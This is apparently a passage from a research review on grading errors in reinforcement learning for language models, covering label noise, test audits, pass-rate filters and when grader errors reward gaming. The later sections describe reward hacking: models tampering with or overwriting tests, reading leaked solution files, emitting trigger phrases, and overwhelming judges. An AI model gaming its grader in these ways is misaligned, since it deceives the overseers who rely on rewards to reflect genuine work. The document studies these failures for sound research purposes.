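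A majority vote among a model's answers is less accurate on hard questions because each answer is less likely to be right. Suppose a model makes nine independent attempts at a question, and each gives either the right answer or the same wrong one. The majority is right 90% of the time if each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time if that chance is 40%. Real votes do better when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer can then win with fewer than half the votes.

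Most comparisons across difficulty levels find more grading errors on harder questions. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of the problems in MATH-500 and 73% of those in the harder AIME 2024. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that label accuracy fell steeply as difficulty increased for a simple baseline method. It fell less for the paper's own method, which starts from a small set of labelled data and gradually moves to harder problems.

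*Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos, found no clear trend with difficulty. The majority label was wrong for 50.8% to 53.5% of groups at every difficulty level. The error rate was 48.2% for a larger model and 56.8% for a smaller one. When the majority label is wrong about half the time even at the easiest level, it has little room to become less reliable on harder questions.

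A wrong label does not always lead to a wrong reward. If the attempts give many different wrong answers, most will not match the wrong label, and the grader will correctly give them no reward. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of rewards were. The decline in *R-Zero*'s label accuracy therefore does not imply an equal rise in wrong rewards.

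### Preference labels

Many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no single correct answer, so a grader may instead learn which of two responses is better. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a judge alongside a Challenger and a Solver. They trained the judge on pairs of responses, assuming in advance which response was better. In some pairs, they ranked the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, because only the Solver had been trained to answer. In the others, they ranked an answer that the models had assembled from smaller subtasks above one that the Solver had written in a single attempt.

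Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8, which compared the two responses in each pair. It agreed that the Solver's answer was better than the Challenger's in 87.9% of pairs in the first round, but in only about 66% as the tasks became harder. They suggest that both models struggled with the later tasks, so their answers became closer in quality. If so, harder tasks made the labels less reliable even though the rule for choosing them had not changed.

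Labels for the answers built from subtasks improved over the same period. Claude preferred those answers in only 21.1% of cases at first, but in roughly 70–80% later. Breaking up a task helps only if the Solver can handle the parts, and the Solver, which helped produce the labels, got better at them with training. Harder tasks therefore did not make every kind of label in this system worse.

### Graders that need not get worse

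A rule-based answer checker compares an answer with the key without solving the problem itself, so the comparison is the same whether the answer took one step or a hundred. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers such checkers accept in mathematics are correct, but that the checkers accept only 86–93% of correct answers on average. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. The most common reasons for these mistaken rejections were differences in language, formatting or notation.

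Difficulty can still affect these checkers indirectly. A hard problem may have a complicated answer with many equivalent forms, while an easy problem's answer may be a whole number. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) also cites earlier work in which rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models formatted their answers in more varied ways. This would make grading mistakes more frequent as the model improves, as would the decline in judges' ability to detect stronger models' errors.

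Task designers can also start from a solution and build a problem around it. For example, it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers and to check that they are the factors of the product, but finding them from the product alone can be extremely hard. Heakl and colleagues applied the same idea to images. A model turned each image into a structured record, such as a list of objects or a table of values from a chart. Fixed programs then generated questions from the record and calculated the answers, using more operations for harder questions. Human raters found 94% of these answers correct, compared with 76% of majority-vote labels. A calculated answer can still be wrong if the record or the question is flawed.

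Formal proof checkers have a similar limitation. The program Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, however difficult the proof is, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks in which some formal statements were trivially true and others impossible to prove. Formal checking therefore removes most errors in grading the proof, but not errors in translating the problem into a formal statement. Translation errors may become more common when the original problem is complicated, although the audit's figures do not test this.

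### Errors that fall on the same task

The attempts in a group share a problem, an answer key and often a style of answer, so a checker that makes a mistake on one attempt may well make it on the others. Xin measured this with the intraclass correlation. A value of 0 means that errors are no more alike within a group than between groups, and a value of 1 means that they affect either every attempt in a group or none of them. In 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight attempts with this correlation give as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent attempts:

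8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

The clumping depended on the form of the answer. The correlation was almost zero for answers with units attached and 0.09 for those with stray spaces at the end, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A partial run with a larger model gave a higher overall correlation, 0.66, but that model also used compressed parameters, so its size may not be the cause.

Part of the correlation may reflect difficulty. If a checker errs often on hard problems and seldom on easy ones, its errors will clump by problem even if they are independent from one attempt to the next. Xin acknowledges this but does not separate the two effects. The calculation also uses the checkers' verdicts and the answer keys, not the human labels that the study collected for 5,556 answers. If it counted some of the model's wrong answers as checker errors, the correlation would partly measure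 how consistently the model fails on the same problems.

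## Which grading errors survive selection and reach the gradient

A grading error that treats every attempt in a group alike has no effect on the update. But if all eight attempts at a task are correct and the grader rejects three, the group produces a gradient even though the model had nothing left to learn from the task. Selecting tasks by pass rate therefore removes the first kind of error but keeps the second, which lets in tasks that only appear to be at the edge of the model's ability.

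### How errors change the measured pass rate

Let p be a task's true pass rate and q the pass rate that results from the grader's verdicts. FNR is the false-negative rate and FPR the false-positive rate. A correct attempt passes with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

The chance of a gradient-carrying group depends on q, because the algorithm works with rewards and has no access to correctness.

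If a model never solves a task but the grader accepts 20% of its wrong answers, p is 0 and q is 20%, the same pass rate as a task the model really solves one time in five. About 83% of groups of eight then carry gradient, and every reward in them goes to a wrong answer. If the model always solves a task but the grader rejects 30% of its answers, q is 70%, about 94% of groups carry gradient, and every attempt marked wrong is correct. A filter that keeps tasks with pass rates from 10% to 80%, like the one in *VeriGraph*, would usually admit both tasks.

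Both examples assume that the grader errs independently on each attempt. Errors that cluster by task are less likely to survive, because they make a group more likely to be graded all passes or all failures. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between answer checkers' errors in the same group. Suppose false-positive rates average 20% and vary across tasks enough to produce that correlation, following a beta distribution (a standard choice for varying rates). On tasks that the model never solves, only about 37% of groups of eight would then carry gradient, compared with 83% if errors were independent.

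### False passes on hard tasks, false failures on easy ones

The share of rewarded attempts that are correct is

p(1 − FNR) / q

As in the earlier example of a judge, this share falls as tasks get harder, even if the false-positive rate stays the same. The table uses a fairly good grader, with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The last column shows how often the grader is right about both attempts in a pair with one pass and one fail. This matters because a GRPO update compares the passing attempts with the failing ones.

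| True pass rate | Measured pass rate | Passing attempts that are correct | Failing attempts that are correct | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% | 0.1% | 31% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 48% | 0.2% | 48% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% | 1% | 82% |
| 50% | 46% | 98% | 9% | 89% |
| 90% | 81% | over 99% | 48% | 52% |
| 98% | 88% | over 99% | 83% | 17% |

Rewards are most reliable in the middle of the range. At the hard end, half of the positive rewards go to wrong answers when the true pass rate p satisfies p/(1 − p) = FPR/(1 − FNR), which is at about 2% for this grader. A grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers reaches that point at a true pass rate of about 18%, well inside the range that many filters keep.

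A high share of wrong rewards does not necessarily reverse the direction of learning. Gupta and Joshi show that, when errors are random, a correct attempt's expected reward exceeds a wrong one's by

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

The false-positive rate raises every attempt's expected reward equally, so subtracting the group mean removes it. The grader in the table rewards correct attempts 90% of the time and wrong ones 2% of the time, which gives a J of 0.88. Training with this grader therefore still favours correct answers on average, even when only 2% of attempts are correct. However, if the false rewards all go to one recognisable kind of wrong answer, training can reinforce that kind.

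The algorithm also determines how much weight a rare success gets. When one attempt in a group of 16 passes, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.24. GRPO gives the passing attempt an advantage of about 3.9, while MaxRL, which divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation, gives it 15. When half of the attempts pass, both methods give each passing attempt an advantage of 1. A lone success therefore counts for much more than a success on a task of medium difficulty, and at a true pass rate of 2%, about half of lone successes are incorrect attempts that the grader passed.

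Over a whole group, GRPO still gives the most weight to groups split evenly between successes and failures, while MaxRL favours those with rare successes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduced MaxRL, presents this emphasis on hard tasks as the method's main benefit. In the paper's tests of a small Qwen model on MATH-500, MaxRL produced the largest gradients on problems with pass rates close to zero. The paper's derivation assumes that reward equals correctness, but with an imperfect grader, rewards on those problems are the least likely to reflect correct answers.

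On easy tasks, the difference between the two algorithms reverses. A lone failure among 16 attempts has an advantage of about −3.9 under GRPO and −1 under MaxRL. GRPO therefore amplifies false negatives on tasks the model has nearly mastered, and MaxRL does not.

Washbourne and colleagues, who trained ZAYA1-8B, write that a coarse grader is good enough while a model is weak, but that near saturation, small grading errors, incomplete tests and skewed answer distributions can dominate the remaining gradient. Learning then often stalls. They could usually trace a plateau to tasks that were too easy, tasks that were impossible within the model's output limits, or faults in the grader or data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

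They report no measurements of this effect, but the table suggests how it could arise. At a true pass rate of 98%, a group of eight would carry a gradient about 15% of the time under a perfect grader. With the table's error rates, this rises to 63%, and five in six of the attempts graded as failures are correct. Most of the apparent signal on such a task therefore comes from grading errors. An upper limit on pass rates helps, since a limit of 75% would usually exclude a task with a measured rate of 88%. It helps less when the grader rejects correct work so often that a mastered task appears moderately difficult.

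### Strict tests in SWE-Gym

SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 programming tasks for training coding agents, built, like SWE-bench, from changes to real software projects. Before admitting a task, the makers checked that the original project's fix passes the hidden tests and that the unfixed code fails them. A task can pass both checks even if its tests would reject a different correct fix. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited 2,265 of the tasks for such errors and traced the errors through training runs.

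Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined each assertion in the tests, which is a single condition that the code has to meet. They flagged an assertion if a correct fix might fail it because neither the task description nor the existing code contained the necessary information. They did not know how often any model had solved the task. Coding agents then wrote alternative fixes that followed the description but differed in the flagged detail, and ran the tests on them. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected such a fix and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the task. In most cases where the two models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's fixes and debated the verdict.

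The models judged the assertions in 2,001 tasks and found that 1,091 (55%) had at least one test that rejected correct fixes. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour that the description never requested. Other causes were unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices. The researchers repaired 184 tasks, nearly always by adding the missing requirement to the description. They classed the unrepaired tasks as flawed and removed them.

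To compare errors with difficulty, they took 512 tasks in their original form and had the model Qwen3.5-9B attempt each one eight times. It never solved 77 of them and sometimes solved the other 435. Of the never-solved tasks, 57 (74%) were flawed, compared with 85 (20%) of the sometimes-solved ones. The contrast persisted under other definitions:

| Definition of a flawed task | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
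|---|---|---|
| Main definition | 74% | 20% |
| Only verdicts that both models upheld | 68% | 13% |
| Including tasks that the researchers could repair | 83% | 28% |
| Separate labels by human annotators, on a larger pool of tasks | 61% | 21% |

The contrast also held among tasks with similar numbers of tests, so the extra chances for error in tasks with more tests don't fully explain it.

Strict tests themselves lower the pass rate, so these figures, like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, do not show that people write worse tests for harder problems. In the formula, q is close to zero whenever the false-negative rate is close to 1, whatever the value of p. The repairs support this explanation. After the researchers added missing requirements, the model passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. One task had seemed very hard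 because it required a particular error message that its description did not give. When the researchers added the message, the number of passes rose from zero to seven.

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) described a similar pattern in supervised learning, where a model trains on examples with fixed labels. It maps each example by the model's confidence in the given label and by how much that confidence varies during training. *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI* (2024) used the method on Romanian text and describes "hard-to-learn" examples as those with low confidence and low variability. Many of these are likely to be mislabelled. A task the model never solves resembles them because its reward is low and does not vary.

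In supervised learning, a mislabelled example keeps pushing the model towards the wrong label. In reinforcement learning with group-based rewards, many of the errors that cartography would find have no effect on training, because every attempt at those tasks gets the same reward. The remaining errors are in tasks with varying rewards, where a low pass rate no longer identifies them.

### How many flawed tasks reached the gradient

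Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the 512 original tasks in three separate runs, which produced 3,840 groups of eight attempts. Of these groups, 2,365 carried gradient. Flawed tasks that the model had never solved before training made up 11.1% of all groups but only 21, or 0.9%, of those that carried gradient. Training did not make these tasks solvable. Only 0.8% of attempts at them earned a reward, compared with 7.6% of attempts at the never-solved tasks in runs on a set of audited tasks.

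Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved were as active as other tasks:

| Tasks compared | Flawed share of tasks | Flawed share of gradient-carrying groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 tasks (142 flawed) | 27.7% | 20.4% |
| Only the 435 sometimes-solved tasks (85 flawed) | 19.5% | about 20% |

Over the whole set, flawed tasks were under-represented in the gradient. The 85 sometimes-solved ones made up 16.6% of all 512 tasks and 19.5% of the gradient-carrying groups. The 77 never-solved tasks account for this difference, because they contributed almost no gradient and so raised the share of every other kind of task. With them excluded, a flawed task was about as likely as any other to produce a gradient-carrying group. Selection removed the most severe cases of strict testing and left the rest at about their original frequency.

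The 20% estimate has errors in both directions. It leaves out about 37 other sometimes-solved tasks whose descriptions the researchers could repair, although these training runs used the unrepaired versions. On the other hand, two of the researchers checked a sample of flagged assertions without knowing the verdicts. Both agreed with all eight from never-solved tasks, but with only 25 of 37 from sometimes-solved tasks. Counting only verdicts that both language models upheld, the remaining flawed tasks contribute 12.2% of the gradient-carrying groups.

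A flawed task can also produce a valid comparison, for example between a correct fix that passes and a broken one that fails. To see how often the faulty assertions affected the rewards, the researchers disabled them and reran the tests on attempts that had received no reward. They could disable every flagged assertion on 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks, and about 30% of the failed attempts at those tasks then passed. Of 49 gradient-carrying groups, 26 contained at least one such attempt. If the other surviving tasks are similar, roughly a tenth of all gradient-carrying groups in the training runs contained correct work that the tests had rejected because of a faulty assertion. That estimate is based on only 20 tasks, and a fix that passes the remaining tests may still have faults that they miss.

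A task from pandas, a widely used data library, shows what these errors reward. The task is to add a warning when a program uses a certain outdated feature, but the description does not specify the wording. The hidden test requires the exact sentence that the pandas developers chose. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only because their wording differed. The update therefore made the developers' wording more likely, even though the wording did not affect whether the program worked as requested.

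Grading errors on never-solved tasks rarely produce a gradient, but when they do, they can also mislead the model. One task description asked for results to be split into pages in one part of a program, but a test also required this change in a second part. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 did what the description asked and earned no reward. The only rewarded attempt also changed the second part. Training on such cases would teach an agent to do more than its instructions asked.

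Dropping tasks the model never solved, a common filter, would remove 57 of the 142 flawed tasks (40%) but only 4% of the gradient-carrying groups that flawed tasks produced. The researchers tested this by replacing the 77 never-solved tasks with others that the model sometimes solved. Groups in which every attempt failed fell from 20.7% to 8.3% of the total, but flawed tasks still supplied 19.9% of the gradient-carrying groups. The filter saved computing time but removed few of the errors that affect training. This fits the finding that it gave no average gain on new tasks, whereas auditing did.

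These results come from one model and one collection of tasks. The researchers also fixed the share of never-solved tasks at 15%, compared with 54% in the pool they drew from. An unfiltered pool would therefore contain many more flawed tasks, most of which would produce no gradient. The counts treat all groups that produce a gradient as equal, but the runs used Dr. GRPO, which gives evenly split groups more weight than lopsided ones. The flawed tasks' share of the total update could therefore be higher or lower than 20%.

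### Lenient tests

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct program changes that had passed the tests of audited tasks. They counted a change as a false positive only if two language models both judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this rule, 26.1% were false positives. The real share could be considerably higher, because the two models did not agree that the change was correct in another 37.3% of cases. Human checks also suggest that some changes counted as false positives were correct. Of 15 such changes, one annotator judged 10 wrong and the other judged 12 wrong.

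The share of false positives was between 19% and 36% at every pass count. If the false-positive rate were fixed, that share would fall steeply as the pass count rose, as in the earlier table.

If a roughly constant share of passing attempts is wrong, the tests must be more lenient on tasks that seem easy. Suppose that share is a quarter at every pass rate, and the tests reject no correct work. On a task where one attempt in eight passes, the tests must then accept about 3% of wrong attempts. On a task where seven in eight pass, they must accept about 64%. This second task looks easier than it is, because the model's true pass rate is 66%, not the measured 88%. Tests that are too strict have the opposite effect.

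A pass rate gives little information about which tasks produce false positives. A model may pass a task often because it has mastered the problem or because the tests miss most of its mistakes. A filter that excludes tasks with high pass rates will therefore discard some that the model still gets wrong.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a project separate from the SWE-Gym audit, examined false positives during training on simpler tasks. Zhang trained three small models on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. The original tests, which averaged about three per problem, determined the rewards. Zhang counted a rewarded program as a false positive if it failed a much larger set of about 100 extra tests. Before training, each model had attempted every problem 16 times, which showed where the original tests were likely to accept programs that the extra tests rejected.

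The forecast was accurate. On the problems forecast to be leaky, 45.9% of the first model's rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Across the three models, 12–14% of the groups with at least one passing attempt had no genuine pass. In those groups, all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests.

Some problems were fully leaky: every program that passed the initial check failed the extra tests. On these problems, 76.8% of groups had mixed rewards, and so produced a gradient, because the original tests caught some wrong programs and missed others. Only 14.9% of these mixed groups contained any program that passed both sets of tests, compared with 98.8% on problems with no sign of leakiness. Fully leaky problems are therefore close to the hypothetical task with a true pass rate of 0 and a measured rate of 20%, and a filter based on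 pass rates would treat them as useful training material.

The extra tests were not perfect either. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives from the first model and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs. Most of the others came from faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. Roughly halving the shares above therefore gives a better estimate of how much work was incorrect, although the proportion of wrong programs varies between problems.

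False positives reached the gradient mainly on problems with weak tests, and difficulty explained little about where they appeared. The correlation between a problem's measured leakiness and its share of false rewards in training was 0.80, and 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. The share of rewards that were false positives started at its long-run level and did not grow over 400 steps of training.

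### Questions without a correct answer

A filter can increase the share of errors in systems that write their own training questions. *R-Zero* takes its labels from majority votes and has no outside check on whether the Challenger's questions make sense. If a question leaves out a necessary condition or contradicts itself, no answer is correct and every reward is a false positive.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked the model GPT-5.6-Sol whether 200 of the Challenger's questions from each of five rounds were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. *R-Zero* then keeps only questions on which 30–80% of the Solver's answers agree with the most common one. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed this filter were valid. By these figures, an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to enter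 the training set.

This probably happens because the Solver's answers can vary either when a problem is at the edge of its ability or when an ambiguous problem allows several readings. The agreement filter keeps both kinds of problem and removes valid ones that the Solver answers consistently. The Challenger's reward makes this worse because it is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree, and an ambiguous problem can produce that split just as a difficult one can.

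Li and colleagues tested whether the invalid questions did any harm by training Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second version while trying to keep their subject and difficulty the same. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 49.9 after training on the repaired version and 46.5 after training on the original. The comparison holds the number of questions fixed and mostly controls for difficulty, so it is good evidence that invalid questions contributed to *R-Zero*'s decline.

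The paper's own system, R-Quest, first trains the Solver to recognise invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. The Solver then attempts each new question nine times, and the system rejects the question if most attempts call it invalid. The Challenger loses reward for such questions and for repeating kinds of problem. From the fourth round to the tenth, at least 94.5% of the sampled questions were valid. After ten rounds, the model scored 51.9 on the mathematics benchmarks, up from 46.2 before this training, while *R-Zero* scored 34.6. Without the validity check, performance collapsed in the later rounds. R-Quest still selects questions by how far the Solver's answers agree, but it first checks that the questions are valid.

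## When a grading error makes gaming pay

A grading error that reaches the gradient does not always give a model a reason to game the grader. If a grader rejects one correct answer in five at random, honest work earns less than it should, but no other kind of output earns more. A grading error separates the aligned motive from training-gaming only under three conditions:

- Some output earns more reward than the best honest output.
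- The model can find that output.
- The model can tell that the output is not what the designers intended.

A model that finds such an output without recognising it as unintended may still learn to repeat it. Both motives then lead to the same output, so the episode is not divergent, even though training makes the model worse.

### Finding an error and recognising it

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using an otherwise accurate checker that they altered to accept any response containing a chosen phrase. Before training, the model used "let me verify" in 5.9% of its responses and "reason step by" in 12.8%, and responses containing either phrase were worse than average by about the same amount. When the checker rewarded "let me verify", the model did not exploit the loophole and reached 89% accuracy. When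 it rewarded "reason step by", the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%.

A model cannot exploit a trigger that it never produces. Another model in the same study, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the word "python" during training, so a checker that rewarded the word had no effect on it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the natural flaws of judge models. How often a model's responses run into a flaw is a better predictor of which flaw it will exploit than the judge's accuracy or false-positive rate. Chance also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten training runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

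Recognising a grading error is a separate ability. In Zhang's experiment with leaky Python tests, the wrong programs that earned reward look like ordinary mistakes, since the models already wrote the same ones before training. The leak raised the main model's training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new problems that model scored only 0.2 points below one trained with the much larger test suites. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might notice which cases the tests leave out.

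Recognition may also improve with training. Højmark and colleagues found that a late checkpoint of o3 responded more strongly to beliefs about its grader than an earlier one did, and they suspect that reinforcement learning is the main cause. Tracking what the grader rewards scores well under almost any grading rule, so training should favour it.

### Five kinds of error

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Gaming normally depends on the biases. The table applies the three conditions to four kinds of grading error and to an environment that leaks the answer.

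| Case | Does some output earn more than the honest one? | Do the motives lead to different behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | No, if correct answers pass more often than wrong ones | No |
| A rejection the model cannot predict | Perhaps, but the model cannot find it | No |
| A wrong answer key the model can predict | Yes, the answer in the key | Yes, if the model knows that the key is wrong |
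| A false positive the model can trigger | Yes, if honest work sometimes fails | Yes, if the model knows that the trigger is not part of the task |
| A leaked answer with a sound grader | Yes, if honest work sometimes fails | Yes, if the designers wanted the model to work out the answer |

#### Random errors

When grading errors are random, the J defined earlier (1 − FPR − FNR) is the difference in expected reward between a correct answer and a wrong one, so honest work earns the most reward on average whenever J is positive. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the size of this difference but not its sign.

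*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
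| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Their theory predicts that random grading errors slow learning but don't change its final outcome, as long as J stays above zero. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, which was too early to confirm this.

When J is negative, even random errors reward gaming. In the last row of the table, a wrong answer passes 60% of the time and a correct one 50%, so a model would pass more often by deliberately answering wrongly. Rad and colleagues expect tests to become less reliable as programming problems get harder, and say that the tests' verdicts could eventually be no better than chance, but they do not measure this.

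Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, also assume that J is positive. They correct each reward r by replacing it with

(r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

On average, the correction recovers the true reward if errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, for example when a stock phrase makes a judge more lenient. The correction widens the gap in reward between a pass and a fail, but a pass still earns more, so the model still gains by using a phrase that turns a fail into a pass.

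#### Rejections

Some rejections depend on details that a model can't infer from the task. In one of the SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues audited, the hidden test uses a private method and a private option that the task description never names. Unless a model remembers the project's code, it can't guess them, so a training-gamer would write the same fix as a model with the aligned motive.

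The pandas task whose test requires the developers' exact warning is different, because a model can guess or recall the sentence. The base model already did so in two of eight attempts. In two of the training runs, the task came up six times, for a total of 48 attempts. Nineteen of these would have passed if the test had not checked the wording, but only the eight that matched the developers' sentence earned a reward.

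This rejection rewards guessing what the test contains. A model with the aligned motive has no reason to prefer the developers' sentence to another clear warning, but a training-gamer has a strong reason to. The guess does no harm to the software, because the developers' sentence is also a good warning. The conflict is greater in the task whose test required a change that the description never mentioned, because an agent that did only what the description asked earned no reward. The audit also found tests that required unrequested behaviour more often than tests that required exact strings, which appeared in about a fifth of its findings.

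When a checker predictably rejects correct work, a model can also learn to change the form of that work. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to add repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make errors. Both models could then improve at arithmetic, but an English-speaking user would not want either habit.

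#### Predictable wrong keys

In the earlier integral example, the two motives led to different answers only because the model knew both the correct value and the author's likely mistake. A model that makes the same mistake as the author submits the wrong answer honestly.

Wrong keys can lower a model's accuracy even without gaming. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that used a model's own wrong answers as keys. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The model could easily match these keys, but it may have done so by trying to solve the problems rather than by gaming the grader.

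One possible case comes from a commercial model. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video commentary by Papirus on a document Anthropic published about the model, describes a mathematics problem with a wrong answer in the training data. The model's reasoning repeatedly arrived at 24, but it kept writing 48. If this second-hand account is accurate, the model had learned to give the training data's wrong answer out of habit, even when its own reasoning contradicted it.

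*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that an exploit spreads to new questions when it is tied to a form of response, but stays within the training set when it is tied to one answer. A single wrong key may therefore teach a model little beyond one wrong answer. A model would probably have to reason about its grader to learn the broader lesson that guessing what the key's author wrote is rewarded.

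#### Triggerable false positives

A trigger that works on every task is easier to learn. Egashira and colleagues compared several checkers, including one that accepted any response containing the word "Certainly" and one that did the same for "python". The two models began with accuracies of 20.6% and 16.2%, and finished training as follows:

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
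| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two words had different effects because different behaviour came with them. Models that learned to say "Certainly" put it at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. Their accuracy stopped improving because nearly every attempt passed, which left no differences to learn from. Models that learned to say "python" wrote imitation code and invented its output. The same pattern appeared in repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

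Models also find triggers that nobody planted. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, used the benchmark's judge to provide rewards in training. The agent learned to overwhelm the judge with increasingly complicated text, and adding a style check stopped this. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of responses in which a model exploited its tests from 56% to 98%. The share of responses that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

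#### Leaked answers

A grader can mark every answer correctly and still reward behavior the designers did not want. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played the word game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. A model could read the file and submit the solution, and the grader would correctly accept it. The designers' mistake was leaving the file where models could read it, so a better grader would not prevent this kind of cheating.

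The experimenters placed the file at six levels of difficulty, from in plain view to encrypted and buried among many folders. Models read it less often as it became harder to find. Two of the five models read it in every run when it was in plain view and never at any harder level. More capable models may find leaks that weaker ones could not reach, so the number of divergent episodes can grow with ability even if the tasks stay the same.

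### Why the same loophole is worth more on hard tasks

Suppose honest work earns a reward with probability p and gaming earns one with probability h. If a reward is worth 1, the expected gain from gaming is

h − p

A trick that always works adds 0.1 to the expected reward on a task that the model solves honestly 90% of the time, and 0.9 on a task that it solves honestly 10% of the time. The incentive to game can therefore be concentrated on hard tasks even if loopholes are equally common on easy ones.

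This formula assumes that gaming replaces honest work. If a model can do both, as when it writes a real solution and also tampers with the tests, it fails only if both methods fail. When the two succeed independently, adding the trick raises the expected reward by

1 − (1 − p)(1 − h) − p = h(1 − p)

| Honest success rate, p | Replacing honest work, h = 1 | Replacing honest work, h = 0.5 | Adding a trick with h = 0.5 to honest work |
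|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

On easy tasks, an unreliable trick is therefore a poor substitute for honest work, but it can still be worth adding to an honest attempt. A model in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tampered with the test function in about 90% or more of its responses at every level of difficulty. The tampering changed the reward only when the accompanying solution was wrong, which happened more often on hard problems.

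The same difference appears in a GRPO update. Suppose one of eight attempts uses a trick that always passes the grader. On a hard task where the seven honest attempts fail, the gaming attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. On an easy task where six of the seven honest attempts pass, it gets +0.38, the same as each honest success, so the update doesn't favor gaming over honest success.

The incentive to game the grader is greatest on tasks beyond the edge of the model's ability, which it never solves honestly. Such a task produces no gradient until a trick succeeds. The rewards then differ, and the trick is the only behaviour that the update reinforces. If a filter drops never-solved tasks before the model finds a trick, the largest remaining incentives are on the hardest tasks it keeps.

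### Evidence for the incentive

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied models that could overwrite their own tests. The models first tried to cheat, turned to honest solutions when cheating failed, and later returned to cheating with more success. When the researchers replaced medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving problems honestly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer problems, still returned to cheating.

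Easier problems differ from hard ones in many ways, so the researchers also varied the amount of honest reward directly. They kept the easier mixture and limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to cheating sooner. This is good evidence that scarce honest reward encourages gaming, although the limit changed how much the models learned from honest successes rather than how often they succeeded.

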